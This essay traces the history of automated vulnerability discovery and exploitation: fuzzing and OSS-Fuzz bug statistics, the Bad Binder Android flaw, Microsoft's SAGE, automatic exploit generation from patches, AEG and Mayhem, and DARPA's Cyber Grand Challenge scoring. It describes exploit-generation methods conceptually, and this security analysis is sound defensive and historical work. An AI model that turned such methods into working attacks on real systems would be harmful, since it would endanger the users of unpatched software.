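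If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, the saving disappears, because a nearly correct input runs the same code as a completely wrong one. A simple coverage-guided fuzzer fails on the condition 3x + 7 = 1,000,000 for the same reason, although symbolic execution solves it immediately. But Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2016) note in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing As Markov Chain* that coverage-guided fuzzing requires no program analysis. It therefore avoids the explosion in the number of paths that limits symbolic execution and works on large programs.

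### Google pays for the machines

AFL was free, but someone still had to set it up and run it, and many widely used programs depended on a few volunteers. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, showed the danger in 2014. It had been in the library for two years and affected about two million web servers. It is now a standard demonstration of what a fuzzer can find.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, a fund that technology companies had set up after Heartbleed. The service tests important open-source programs for free. A project's developers supply instructions for compiling the program and write fuzz targets, short functions that pass the fuzzer's data to the code under test. Google then compiles new versions as the software changes, runs the fuzzers on its own machines, removes duplicate crashes and identifies the range of changes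 that introduced each bug. It sends the developers a private report with an input that reproduces the bug, and later reruns that input to check the fix. The report becomes public 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

According to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, by May 2025 the service had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,311 enrolled projects in September 2025.

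These totals do not show how long attackers could have used the flaws, and studies of bug lifetimes seem at first to disagree about that. Ding and Le Goues examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz reported in 316 projects up to October 2020. The median bug took 5 days to detect and another 5.3 days to fix. In *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023), Keller, Meyers and Meneely examined 44,102 reports. Developers fixed the median bug 2 days after detection, but it had been in the code for 324 days.

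The difference comes mainly from when each team started counting. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's estimate of when a crash first became possible. Keller and colleagues searched each project's history for the change that had probably introduced the faulty code, and identified it for only about 8,100 of the reports. Their count can therefore include years before the project joined OSS-Fuzz or before anyone wrote a fuzz target that reached the bug.

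*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects and found that many bugs existed before the project enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, which made the detection rate high in the early sessions. But an analysis of about 23,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, cited in *Raise or Check?* (2026), found that recent code changes had introduced 77% of them. Developers who find and fix such a bug within two weeks often do so before the next release. Automation should help defenders most when they can fix bugs before release, and OSS-Fuzz provides the best evidence that it does.

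Most of the bugs would have been of limited use to an attacker. Keller and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz classed 21% of its findings as security-related. In Ding and Le Goues's sample, 52% of the bugs belonged to types that mainly make a program crash, hang or run out of memory. Only 2% were buffer overflow writes, which put data past the end of the space reserved for it and sometimes let an attacker take control. Developers fixed those in a median of 2.8 days, faster than most other types.

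The 90-day deadline pushes developers to fix bugs, but attackers gain something from it too, because bugs left unfixed become public when it passes. Ding and Le Goues found that 22% of the publicly visible bugs, 5,148 in all, had no confirmed fix, and most of these had become public because the deadline had passed. Developers had left 86% of the hard-to-reproduce bugs unfixed but only 12% of the others, so much of the list was probably useless to an attacker.

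### An attacker who starts second

Anyone can download the same fuzzers that Google uses. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, studied how much fuzzing improves with more computing power. They ran AFL and a similar fuzzer, libFuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They then simulated larger numbers of machines by shortening the recorded times. Dividing each time by eight, for instance, gave the result for eight perfectly coordinated machines, though real machines would do somewhat worse.

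More machines found the same bugs proportionally faster. In one set of programs with known flaws, 512 machines would have needed less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding each additional bug in the same amount of time required multiplying the number of machines, because fuzzers find the easy bugs first. Suppose a random input triggers one of a program's bugs once in a thousand tries, another once in ten thousand, another once in a hundred thousand, and so on. Ten times as many inputs will then reveal only about one more bug.

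This puts an attacker who follows a well-funded defender at a disadvantage. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding bugs, so Google uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds and fixes five additional critical bugs. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find at most five unknown critical bugs. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, would have at most about a 15% chance of finding even one.

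That last estimate looks too low. In their basic model every input is a random draw, so an attacker who starts second adds draws to those the defender has already made. If 100 times as many inputs reveal five more bugs, the attacker can expect to find 5 × log(1 + m) / log(100) new bugs, where m is the attacker's number of machines divided by the defender's.

| Attacker's machines compared with the defender's | Expected number of new bugs |
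|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.1 |
| The same number | 0.75 |
| Twice as many | 1.2 |
| 100 times as many | 5 |

An attacker with Google's resources would therefore have about an even chance of finding something, rather than a 15% chance. Böhme and Falk's main point still holds after this correction, because an attacker with 1% of those resources would have only about a 1% chance, and few attackers have even that much computing power.

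The defender's head start depends on both sides using the same fuzzer in the same way. An attacker who writes a fuzz target for code the defender never tested is not behind. The defender must also have fixed the bugs it found, because known bugs are easy to find again. Some bugs occur so often that they stop the fuzzer from testing the code beyond them, which also makes them the easiest for an attacker to find. Ding and Le Goues found that developers were slower to fix these bugs, taking a median of 12 days compared with 4 days for others.

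### Bad Binder

The kernel is the core of an operating system, and a program that takes control of it controls the whole machine. Google's syzkaller is a fuzzer that tests kernels by generating sequences of system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel, rather than by altering files. It builds these sequences from handwritten descriptions of the available calls and the data each one accepts. Since 2017 an automated service called syzbot has used syzkaller to test the latest versions of Linux continuously.

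By June 2021 syzbot had reported more than 4,000 bugs, according to *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021). It was finding a new one at least every 0.4 days, while developers took 51 days on average to fix one. At those rates, more than a hundred bugs were waiting for a fix at any time. Unlike OSS-Fuzz, syzbot published its reports immediately, usually with a test program that triggered the bug, so attackers could read them as soon as developers could.

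One of those reports concerned a flaw in Binder, the part of Android's kernel that lets apps and system services communicate. Stone (2019), of Google's Project Zero, which looks for zero-days, reconstructed what happened to the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2019-2215 and nicknamed Bad Binder.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | Syzbot reports the flaw on public mailing lists |
| February 2018 | Developers fix it in Linux 4.14 and in three versions of the Android kernel |
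| Late summer 2019 | Google receives information that the spyware company NSO Group has an exploit for an unidentified Android flaw |
| 26 September 2019 | Project Zero tells the Android team that the old Binder bug matches |
| 3 October 2019 | Project Zero makes the flaw public |
| 6 October 2019 | Android adds the fix to its monthly security bulletin |
| 7 October 2019 | Google begins offering the update to owners of affected Pixel phones |

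The February 2018 fix never appeared in Android's monthly security bulletins, which tell phone makers what to patch, so many phones already on sale never got it, including Google's own Pixel and Pixel 2. Stone estimated that the flaw affected most Android devices made before September 2018. Neither syzbot's report nor the Linux patch had described it as a security problem, and it had no CVE entry until Project Zero reported it. The Android team gave phone makers an update within 24 hours of learning what the bug could do.

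The evidence that attackers used the flaw is strong but indirect. Project Zero had marketing material for the exploit and information that NSO's customers used it to install the company's Pegasus spyware. Stone compared the details with the kernel's change history and found that only this bug fitted all of them. The team considered this convincing enough to give Android 7 days before publication instead of the usual 90. However, Stone (2020) confirms in *CVE-2019-2215* that Project Zero never obtained a copy of the exploit. Zou and colleagues go further than Stone and write as if Google had directly observed the attacks.

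It is also unclear whether the fuzzer helped the attackers. They could have learned of the bug from syzbot's public report or from the patch, or discovered it themselves, possibly before November 2017. But the case shows that a fuzzer can find a flaw, and developers can fix it within three months, without protecting most of the people at risk. In September 2019 the fix had been public for 19 months, but Pixel 2 owners had no update to install, so for them the flaw was effectively still a zero-day.

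### Serious bugs with harmless names

Developers might have spread the Binder fix sooner if they had known how serious the bug was. Zou and colleagues wanted to know how many other syzbot reports understated the danger. A fuzzer normally stops a test at the first sign of trouble and names the bug after it. That is sensible for finding bugs, since the program's later behaviour is little help in identifying the original mistake. But if the first symptom is a warning message or an unauthorised read of memory, the report won't show whether the bug could also let an attacker change memory or take control of the kernel.

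Zou and colleagues built SyzScope, a tool that starts from the test program in a bug report. It lets the kernel continue past the first error, tries variations of the test, and uses symbolic execution to check whether more dangerous effects are possible. The researchers applied it to more than a thousand bugs that looked minor and found that 183 of them, over 15%, had high-risk effects. In 42 cases, an attacker might have been able to control which instructions the kernel ran. The researchers did not build full exploits, so some of the 183 may have been unusable in practice.

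The labels matter because developers use them to set priorities. Developers took 37 days on average to start fixing kernel bugs that let a program write to memory it had already released, compared with 63 days for bugs that seemed to allow only reading. Ubuntu took an average of 59 days to adopt the Linux patches for one dangerous type of bug and 83 days for bugs that had produced only a warning. One bug that Zou and colleagues showed to be dangerous had gone almost four months without a fix and never received a CVE entry.

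An attacker willing to study the public list could therefore have found serious flaws that defenders were treating as minor. This is probably the clearest advantage that fuzzing gave attackers, although using it took a lot of work and nobody knows how many did. *SoK: Automating Kernel Vulnerability Discovery and Exploit Generation* (Kurmus, Mambretti and colleagues, 2025) describes finding kernel bugs as cheap and fast, but turning one into an exploit as hard to automate and usually requiring highly skilled labour. While that was true, fuzzers gave attackers many more bugs than they could use, whereas defenders could use nearly all of theirs because fixing a bug does not require knowing how to exploit it.

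### Why defenders gained more in some places

Google was well placed to defend its Chrome browser because it owned the code and the machines, employed the people who fixed the bugs, and could update users' browsers automatically. By 2020, according to Böhme and Falk, it had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome by fuzzing alone. OSS-Fuzz provided free computing to fuzz other people's software, but maintainers still had to find time to write fuzz targets and fixes, and OSS-Fuzz could not control when users received updates.

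Some projects joined OSS-Fuzz and then did little more. In December 2024 a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a program that handles audio and video on many Linux desktops, after OSS-Fuzz had been testing it for seven years. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* explains that GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL had 139. The article also suggests that enrolling can give developers a false sense of security, even when their program fails to compile and Google isn't testing it. About 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, according to a study cited in *Raise or Check?*.

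Other programs depended on code that nobody was fuzzing. Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu, had 16 fuzzers and respectable coverage of about 60%. But Ubuntu's document viewer also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format, which OSS-Fuzz did not test. The same GitHub researcher found a critical flaw in it, and a colleague showed that an attacker could take over a computer if its user opened a malicious file.

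Even a good fix may not reach people who install software from someone other than its original developers. Ding and Le Goues could connect only 98 of the 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs to CVE entries. They may have missed some, but companies that rely on CVE entries to decide what to patch would not have heard about most of the serious bugs. People who install every new version get the fixes anyway, but those who install only listed security patches miss the unlisted ones, as the Pixel 2 owners did.

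Google has recently tried to reduce the work that its reports create. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, acknowledge that finding more vulnerabilities adds to maintainers' burden. Since July 2026, OSS-Fuzz has attached patches written by CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, to some of its reports on C and C++ programs. Each patch goes through the usual automatic tests, and for now Google engineers also review it. The patches should help overworked maintainers, but they would not have helped with Bad Binder, where developers had already written a patch but phone makers had not delivered it.

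### What the fuzzers missed

Some old flaws survived because no fuzz target (the small test program that a fuzzer runs) reached them. Google began using language models to write fuzz targets in August 2023, and The Hacker News (2024) reports that these added more than 370,000 lines of tested code across 272 projects. They also exposed a flaw that had probably been in OpenSSL for two decades, which Google said the existing human-written targets could not have found. Other targets were faulty. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes an audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz targets that led to 53 proposed corrections and uncovered a 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw.

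A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code without triggering the bug, because the line may fail only for certain values. In an example from GitHub's article, a fuzzer runs a function 1,910 times without finding a division by zero that occurs only when one number equals 4,312. Coverage doesn't help, because the function runs the same code whatever the number is. Fuzzers also tend to miss bugs that need very large inputs or long running times, because they depend on trying many small inputs quickly. One flaw in the library libxml2 required more than 2 gigabytes of data to trigger, while AFL normally limits inputs to about 1 megabyte.

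The video library FFmpeg had received far more attention than GStreamer. OSS-Fuzz had found more than 200 bugs in it by October 2020, according to Ding and Le Goues's data. Yet one FFmpeg flaw, exploitable since 2010, went undiscovered until Claude Mythos Preview found it in 2026. According to Anthropic, automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The line fails only when a single video frame consists of far more separate pieces than any normal video contains. A coverage-guided fuzzer was not steered towards such large numbers, because increasing the number of pieces did not make any new code run. A language model can read the code and work out what an extreme number would do without needing a file that contains it.

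## Symbolic execution and the first exploit generators

Fuzzers tend to miss flaws that depend on one exact value. Symbolic execution can often find these flaws by solving for that value. From about 2007, Microsoft used the technique to find many bugs in its products before release, while academic researchers used it to generate exploits. Their exploit generators worked only on fairly simple flaws, and there is little sign that attackers or defenders came to depend on them.

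### SAGE at Microsoft

Windows can read more than 360 file formats (Godefroid, 2020, *Fuzzing: Hack, Art, and Science*). A bug in the code that reads any of them could let an attacker take over the computer of someone who opens a malicious file. Microsoft already required its developers to fuzz this code when *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) introduced SAGE to find bugs that random fuzzing missed.

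SAGE runs a program on a valid file and records each condition that the file's contents meet along the way. For each condition in turn, it keeps all the earlier ones, reverses that one, and uses a solver to look for a file that meets this new set of conditions. The new file should follow the same path through the program up to that point and then go the other way. SAGE tests all the new files for crashes, then repeats the process with the one that ran the most new code.

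If a program checks a file's first four bytes one at a time, a coverage-guided fuzzer needs about 4,096 tries on average to pass all four checks. SAGE needs at most four, because each run reveals the next condition and the solver supplies a byte that meets it. If the program compares all four bytes in a single step, which defeats a simple fuzzer, SAGE needs only one try.

Each of these tries takes much longer, however. *Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013) describes one pass over a large Office program as it read a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions, which gave SAGE nearly 26,000 conditions to reverse. The solver found new files for 2,980 of them and showed that the rest could not be reversed. The pass took about an hour, while an ordinary fuzzer can run thousands of tests a second.

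Microsoft had the computing power for this. By 2013 SAGE was running on an average of 200 machines every day and had used more than 500 machine-years of computing, a total that passed 1,000 by 2020. An early version found more than 30 new bugs in Windows programs already on sale. It also found a flaw in the animated-cursor code that extensive random fuzzing had missed, although Microsoft had learned of that flaw by other means and patched it in 2007.

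The best-known result comes from the development of Windows 7, when SAGE found about a third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by fuzzing files. Testers usually ran SAGE last, so it found bugs that every other tool had missed. The figure covers only bugs in file-reading code that fuzzing could find, not all the flaws in Windows 7. It also doesn't show that SAGE was better than random fuzzing on untested code, because the other tools had already removed the easy bugs.

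SAGE analyses the executable file, so an attacker with a similar tool could have searched Windows for bugs the same way. Free tools based on symbolic execution were available. But Microsoft searched first, with more machines, and could fix what it found before release. Bounimova and colleagues put the savings at millions of dollars, since a patch for Windows has to reach more than a billion computers. An attacker who found a bug that Microsoft had missed would have had only a crash, and in 2014 *Automatic Exploit Generation* still described automatically turning SAGE's bugs into exploits as an unsolved problem.

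### Exploits from patches

An attacker who starts from a patch has much less searching to do. The old and new versions of the program differ mainly where the flaw was, and specialists had been comparing versions by hand for years to find out what a patch fixed. Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues (2008), in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, tried to automate the work from start to finish. They call the original program P and the patched one P′, and use a rule φ that classifies each run of a program as safe or unsafe. The aim is to find an input x for which

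φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

Their method works because programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check that rejects dangerous inputs. The new check shows where the flaw is and which inputs trigger it. In the paper's main example, a program adds 2 or 3 to a number from the user, which triggers the flaw if the total is too large for 32 bits. Only three of the roughly 4.3 billion possible inputs do this, but all three fail the patch's check, so a solver can find one immediately.

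An existing tool first compares the two versions and lists the new checks. The researchers' software then builds a formula for inputs that reach a check and fail it, and a solver looks for such an input. Finally, the researchers run the old version on that input to see whether the input does any harm.

Brumley and colleagues tested the method on five flaws that Microsoft had recently patched, and it produced a harmful input for each. They knew of no public exploit for three of the flaws.

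| Where the flaw was | Time, including the comparison of versions | What the generated input did |
|---|---|---|
| Component used by Internet Explorer | 378 seconds | Crashed the program; later gave control of it |
| Web server filter | 28 seconds | Revealed protected files |
| Network service | 186 seconds | Froze the computer |
| Graphics component | 119 seconds | Crashed the program; later gave control of it |
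| Reader for PNG images | 131 seconds | Crashed the program; later gave control of it |

The researchers gained control in three cases only by repeating the attack until it worked. They had to confirm two of the five results by hand because they had no automatic test for that kind of harm. No single version of the method worked on every flaw. One version analysed a recorded run of the program and succeeded on three flaws, another considered many paths at once and succeeded on two, and a combination of both succeeded on four. The method didn't apply to patches that fixed a flaw without adding a check, for instance by reserving more memory.

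### Are staged updates dangerous?

Software makers usually spread an update over hours or days so that their servers can handle the traffic. Brumley and colleagues argued that this gives a large advantage to whoever receives the patch first, because anyone with the patch "should be considered armed with an exploit." They cited a study of Windows Update in which 80% of machines took about 24 hours to check for a new patch. Their own tool needed minutes to produce an exploit, and the Slammer worm had reached most vulnerable machines within minutes. An attacker who received the patch early could therefore attack most other vulnerable machines before they could download it.

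"Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible" (2008) acknowledges that its method didn't work on every flaw. It argues that defenders should plan for capable attackers, and so should treat automatic exploitation of patches as practical once it has worked on several real programs.

They proposed three remedies, each with problems that they acknowledged:

- **Obfuscation.** The maker could change so much of the program's code that the important difference would be hard to find. Nobody knew how much change would be enough, and it might slow the program down.
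- **Encryption.** The maker could send out the patch in encrypted form over a day or so, then release a short key to everyone at once. Computers that were offline would miss the key, and everyone else would wait longer for the fix, even if some attackers were already using the flaw.
- **Faster delivery.** Users' computers could pass the patch to each other instead of all downloading it from the maker. This would still miss offline computers and might not be fast enough.

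Halvar Flake, a security researcher who had published a method for comparing versions of a program in 2004, objected most strongly to obfuscation. In *Patch obfuscation etc* (2008), he pointed out that it would make Microsoft's debugging much harder and stop users from checking that a patch didn't contain a back door. He added that attackers would eventually learn to undo it, and defenders might not find out when they had. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) also predicted an arms race and noted that users already complained about slow and faulty patches, but suggested obfuscation might be worth considering for a few critical bugs.

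Flake thought encryption would do less damage but also little good, because he doubted that download speed was what delayed patching. He had no objection to faster delivery. His doubt points to a serious weakness in the argument about staged updates, since many administrators leave a patch uninstalled for months after it becomes available, as the phf case showed. Giving everyone the patch at the same moment protects people who install it at once, but doesn't shorten the much longer delay among those who don't.

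### Objections from people who wrote exploits

The paper caused alarm when it came out in April 2008. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a group of volunteers who watch for attacks, covered it under the headline *The Patch Window is Gone*. Within weeks, Clausing (2008), a member of the group, called the result significant in *More on automated exploit generation*, but wrote that "the sky is not falling" and referred readers to Flake's post.

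Flake mainly objected to how Brumley and colleagues used the word "exploit". They applied it to any input that breaks the safety rule, so an input that only caused a crash counted. Flake refused to call a crash a compromise, because getting from one to the other often takes long and difficult work, especially on systems with modern protections. Contributors to *Two thoughts for the day*, a discussion on the security mailing list Dailydave, made the same criticism.

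The comparison with Slammer depends on this distinction, because a worm must take control of each machine to spread from it, and an input that only crashes machines can't do that. Brumley and colleagues did gain control in three of their five cases, which Flake's summary leaves out. But they needed repeated attempts, and a worm that usually crashes its target would spread much less reliably than Slammer did.

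Errata Security divided the work of turning a patch into an exploit into five steps: find what changed, work out which inputs the change affects, reach that code from outside, use the flaw to take control of the program, and adapt the exploit to different versions of the target. It thought the paper had automated only the second step, which usually took an expert a couple of minutes. That is a little unfair, because several of the tests began with an ordinary web page, web request or network message, so they covered part of the third step. But the tool offered little help with the last two steps, and Errata Security wrote that the fourth alone could take several days.

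Errata Security also worried about exploits made largely by hand. For a major flaw, it expected somebody to have a working one within 24 hours of the patch. Comparing this with the Windows Update figures gives a rough idea of what full automation would have added. About 80% of machines would have checked for the patch after 24 hours, but if machines check at a steady rate, less than 1% would have done so in the six minutes that the slowest of the five tests took. A reliable generator would therefore have increased the share of machines that had not yet checked when an exploit was ready from about 20% to more than 99%, but the added exposure would have been limited to that first day.

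Defenders analysed patches too. The people who found the flaw behind the 2003 Blaster worm refused to publish details, so the Errata Security blogger, who was then working on a product that blocks attacks, compared the old and new versions of Windows and built an exploit from the difference. His team learned from the exploit what an attack would look like and how to block it. By 2008 many security companies were doing the same.

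Gunter Ollmann (2008), a security researcher, discussed the economics in a blog post on the paper. Criminals paid high prices for an exploit within hours of a patch and almost nothing a day or two later, so they valued speed. But a reliable generator would take skilled people a long time to build and maintain, and those people could already write exploits by hand fast enough to satisfy their employers. Ollmann knew of no commercial tool that automated the whole process. He expected the first good one to come from someone showing off their skills, and thought it unlikely to change the overall threat much.

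His reasoning fits Carlini and colleagues' formula for the value of an attack. A generator saves money only if it costs less than the labour it replaces, and in 2008 it replaced the cheapest part of an attack. That has changed because language-model agents can also do the later steps.

### AEG and Mayhem

The patch-based method worked only after someone else had found and fixed the flaw. In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon that included Brumley presented AEG, which started from the program alone, looked for a flaw and then tried to exploit it. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) describes AEG as the first system to cover the whole process.

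To do this, AEG used two shortcuts to deal with the enormous number of paths through a program. The first was to work out in advance what any successful attack would require, such as an input of at least a certain length, and ignore all paths that didn't fit. If this settled 10 of a program's 30 branches, it would cut the number of paths from about a billion to about a million. The second was to start searching around harmless mistakes, because a programmer who was confused about one line may also have got the next one wrong.

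Other specialists thought the group had exaggerated what AEG could do. In *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*, Sean Heelan, who had written a master's thesis on exploit generation at Oxford in 2009, called the AEG paper disappointing at best and said it contained serious factual errors. He also argued that overstated claims mislead journalists and other researchers about which problems deserve attention.

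Mayhem followed in 2012 and needed only a program's executable file. A later version won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Mayhem's designers tried it on 52 bugs that their crude fuzzer found in Debian. Checking by hand, they found that five of the bugs could give an attacker control of the program. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five, taking half a second to 28 seconds for each. It failed on the fifth because the solver couldn't handle one condition. That condition turned out to be unnecessary, and after the researchers removed it, Mayhem finished in under five seconds.

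Four out of five is a good result, but the test material was easy. The bugs were in small utilities, and the fuzzer had already supplied an input that crashed each one. Outsiders could not normally reach some of these programs, including the one Mayhem's designers used as their main example. Mayhem also found previously unknown flaws in a few media and network programs that outsiders could reach. Its designers wrote that, as of February 2013, such tools could usually handle programs about the size of a common Linux utility, but not Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader, and that people still wrote most exploits by hand.

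### Why the generators stayed narrow

The number of paths was the largest obstacle. Solving a single formula was rarely a problem, and in one of the Carnegie Mellon group's experiments the solver took a second or less on 99.98% of the 5.6 million formulas it completed. Considering many paths together was harder. For the network flaw in the 2008 study, Brumley and colleagues could solve a formula that covered 496 paths in about 20 seconds. When they included one more procedure, the number of paths rose to 10,416 and the solver ran out of memory.

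SAGE had the same problem, but it mattered less there. Its users wanted any new bug, so it could follow the easy paths and abandon the rest. An exploit generator has to get through one particular path, and it fails if that path is too hard. Shortcuts could make this worse. An early version of the Carnegie Mellon researchers' tools guessed a single value for certain memory addresses instead of considering all the possibilities, and it missed 40% of the exploitable bugs in their test set.

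Operating systems also gained protections that make flaws harder to exploit. One stops the computer from running data as instructions, and another moves a program's parts to unpredictable places in memory each time it starts. An exploit that works without these protections will usually crash a program that has them. In 2011 members of the same group showed that software could adapt some exploits to get past both protections, as Windows 7 and Linux then implemented them, if part of the program's code stayed in a fixed place. Software makers could remove that weakness, so each improvement in the protections made more work for anyone maintaining a generator.

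Researchers also concentrated on a few kinds of flaw. *A Systematic Literature Review on Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (Bui, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) covers 66 papers published from 2005 to 2023. Only 12 dealt with exploit generation rather than fuzzing or security testing, and 10 of those were about taking control of a program's instructions. Most exploit generation techniques targeted memory errors in C and C++ programs. Tools for testing websites covered other flaws, but mostly produced tests to show that a flaw existed.

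In their review, Bui and colleagues found public versions of only 11 tools. They suggest that some researchers feared misuse, while others may have had prototypes that nobody else could operate. More than 80% of the papers described their tools as fully automatic, but the reviewers couldn't check this without the tools. They searched only academic papers, so the review doesn't cover what companies or intelligence agencies had built in private.

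Heelan later gave a similar account in a summary of his *PhD Thesis*. He wrote that exploit generation before 2016 had mostly targeted one simple type of memory error, in programs that read files or answer network requests. He didn't expect those designs to work for more complex flaws or against modern protections. Later researchers built more specialised tools, for example for flaws in the Linux kernel, but Jin and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that there was still no general technique that was easy to use.

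### Choosing which bugs to fix first

The designers of AEG and Mayhem presented them mainly as a way for defenders to rank their repairs, and the Debian test shows how much that could help. Developers who fixed the 52 bugs in random order would have to fix about 35, on average, to cover four of the five dangerous ones. With Mayhem's results, they could fix four of the dangerous ones first. In a larger project that began in 2013, the group found more than 13,000 bugs in Debian's programs, of which just over 150, or about 1%, were exploitable.

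The ranking is reliable only for the bugs that the tool manages to exploit. Developers who fixed only those bugs would have left the fifth dangerous bug in place. An attacker doesn't have this problem, because four working exploits are just as useful whether or not the tool missed a fifth. The ranking also can't show whether outsiders can reach the program, so developers still have to judge that.

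Brumley and colleagues made the same case for their 2008 method, suggesting that software makers could use it to decide which bugs to fix first. The argument is weaker there because the method needs a finished patch, which means the maker has already fixed the bug. The method would be more useful to an organisation with many patches to test, which could start with those easiest to turn into an attack.

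### Did criminals use them?

None of these papers or commentaries documents a criminal attack that used an automatically generated exploit. The closest is a 2008 post on Microsoft's Swiss security blog, *shrinking patch windows hit by automated attacks*, which repeated a claim that hackers had begun to automate part of the process with existing tools but named no case. Later that year, a commenter on Flake's post wondered whether such attacks had started, because three pieces of malware had appeared within about a month of Microsoft's patch for a serious Windows flaw, the first a day after the patch. The timing is weak evidence of automation, since Errata Security had already said that people could produce an exploit by hand within 24 hours.

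The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody used such tools, because attackers are secretive and an exploit's code may reveal little about its origin. An attacker might also have used a solver for one difficult step and done the rest by hand, which would leave even less trace. Ollmann's economic argument and the tools' technical limits are better reasons to think that criminals made little use of them. Those reasons apply less to governments, which could pay for years of development and had more use for an exploit that nobody else had.

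## DARPA's contests for automatic attack and repair, 2016 and 2025

The exploit generators of the early 2010s left repairs to people. DARPA ran two contests to develop machines that could find a flaw, prove it and patch it without human help. On its page about the first, the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the agency hoped such machines might "someday overturn today's attacker-dominated status quo."

### Seven machines in Las Vegas

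More than 100 teams entered the Cyber Grand Challenge, which had a budget of $55 million, according to Communications of the ACM. Seven reached the final on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, where the hacker conference DEF CON opened the same day. The contest was based on capture the flag, a game in which teams steal secret data from each other's computers while protecting their own. In the Cyber Grand Challenge the players were programs, each running on a supercomputer with no outside connection, and their builders could only watch.

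Every machine had to defend its own copies of the same programs. The contest used 82 sets of programs, all written for it with deliberate flaws. They ran on DECREE, a tiny operating system with only seven system calls and no file storage. Shellphish, a team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, built the machine that came third. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Phrack, 2017), the team's account, suggests that the contest would have been impossible at the time on a more complicated system. All seven machines used the fuzzer AFL, and Shellphish's combined it with symbolic execution.

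A machine could prove a flaw by crashing a rival's program with values agreed beforehand, which stood for taking control, or by reading a few bytes from a secret block of memory, which stood for stealing data. It could defend itself by replacing its own programs with patched ones, which rivals could download and search for remaining flaws. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence that any machine exploited a flaw that a patch had introduced by accident. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case a rival copied them.

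### Why a patch could lose points

Price and colleagues helped to design the scoring. In each round, a machine's score for each program was

score = availability × security × evaluation

The availability score ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed tests, ran more than 5% slower or used too much memory. Replacing a program also reduced its availability to zero for one round, because the organisers wanted to imitate the effect of downtime. The security score was 2 if no rival exploited the program in that round and 1 otherwise. The evaluation score ranged from 1 for a machine with no working exploit to 2 for one whose exploit worked on all six rivals.

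Suppose a program stays in the game for 20 rounds, and leave out the points for attacking. The machine can patch the program at the start or leave it unpatched.

| Choice | Points if rivals have no exploit | Points if a rival could exploit the original every round |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 40 | 20 |
| Install a perfect patch | 38 | 38 |
| Install a patch that cuts availability to 0.9 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
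| Install a patch that cuts availability to 0.5 | 19 | 19 |

A patch that halves availability is worse than being attacked in every round. Even a perfect patch is worthwhile on average only if the chance of an attack is above 10%, and that threshold rises to 29% for the patch that cuts availability to 0.9. In the final, the machines exploited only 20 of the 82 sets of programs, or 24%. Many of those exploits arrived after several rounds, which left less for a patch to save.

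Shellphish had expected rivals to exploit about 70%, so its machine patched nearly everything. It produced patches for 78 of the 82 sets and had to withdraw 17 of them because they broke the program or slowed it too much. In the team's own tests, fewer than 2% had failed. Downtime alone cost it about 17,000 points. Shellphish later recalculated its result under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
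|---|---|---|
| Patch almost everything (what it did) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch a program only after attacking rivals' copies | 271,506 | First |
| Connect and then do nothing | 255,678 | Third |

A machine that did nothing would have outscored five of the seven machines. The recalculation assumes that the rivals would have behaved the same way, which is probably true because few of them held exploits back.

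This result reflects the contest's scoring rules more than the merits of patching. An exploited program kept half its points, although a real break-in can cost its victim far more than half the value of the service. If an exploited program had kept only a tenth of its points, the patch that cuts availability to 0.9 would have been worthwhile whenever the chance of attack was above 16%, and the actual figure was 24%.

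The rules also failed to reward the kind of repair that the organisers wanted. They penalised extra memory and processing so that machines would correct individual flaws instead of adding general protections to the whole program. But the programs were so small that almost any change would have increased their memory or processing use by a large proportion, so the organisers padded them with unnecessary data and calculations. Teams discovered that they could delete the padding to offset the memory and processing that general protections used.

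### Mayhem's win

Mayhem, which grew out of the exploit generator of the same name, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. The last-placed machine scored 236,248, only 12.5% less. Mayhem patched only ten programs in the whole contest. It exploited ten sets of programs in the first 49 rounds, then broke down and was offline for most of the second half. The breakdown probably lowered its score less than one might expect, because a machine that did nothing scored well under the rules.

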